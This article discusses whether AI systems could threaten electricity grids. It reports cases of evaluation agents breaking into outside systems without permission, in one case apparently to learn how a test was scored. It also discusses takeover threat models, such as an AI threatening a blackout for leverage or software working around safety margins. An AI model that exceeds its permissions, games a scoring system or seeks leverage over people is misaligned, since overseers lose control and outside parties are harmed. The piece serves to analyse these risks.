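AI agents have gained access to outside systems without permission and without an attacker directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

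AISI had its own case the same month, while comparing seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers and found no resulting real-world harm, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

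AISI had deliberately turned off the model companies' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access, so the agents didn't escape from a sealed environment. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that rate applies to models told to attack a simulated network. Scheduling power plants is a very different task, and nobody has published a comparable figure for an AI that does it.

Neither incident is known to have affected physical operations. They are evidence that an agent may take unauthorised action to complete a task, and do so repeatedly before anyone notices, but not that any of these agents was trying to damage infrastructure.

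### What a misaligned AI would gain from a blackout

A blackout alone would probably gain a misaligned AI very little. AI needs electricity, and the backup generators at data centres commonly have fuel for only a day or two. It also needs people to repair its machines and make new chips. A blackout would threaten that work as well as the AI's own power supply, and it would alert people to the problem.

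In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering. They found that this would be extremely hard by any of these means, though they couldn't rule it out. An AI would need, among other things, control of important physical systems and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. Controlling a grid might give it some of that physical control, but it would still depend on people.

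The counterargument is that disruption could serve a larger plan. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that an irrecoverable catastrophe would most likely begin during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Automated systems might then fail one after another, faster than people could regain control. On this view, a blackout matters because it occupies the people who would otherwise intervene. An AI might also gain more by threatening a blackout than by causing one, since a threat leaves its own power supply intact.

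Both arguments could be right. The RAND work is a good reason to doubt that an AI could destroy humanity through control of infrastructure alone. It is much less reassuring about a week-long blackout, which could kill many people without threatening human survival. Christiano's scenario requires many AI systems to have direct control at once, and large Western grids are still far from that.

A misaligned AI might also cause a blackout without gaining anything from it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so to find out how a scoring system worked. Dispatch software that put too much weight on low costs might run lines closer to their limits than its owners intended, or try to get around a safety margin. This seems a more likely danger in the next few years than an AI that plans to bring down a grid. Engineers already know how to guard against it, by keeping the relays and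 safety margins in equipment that the software has no permission to change.
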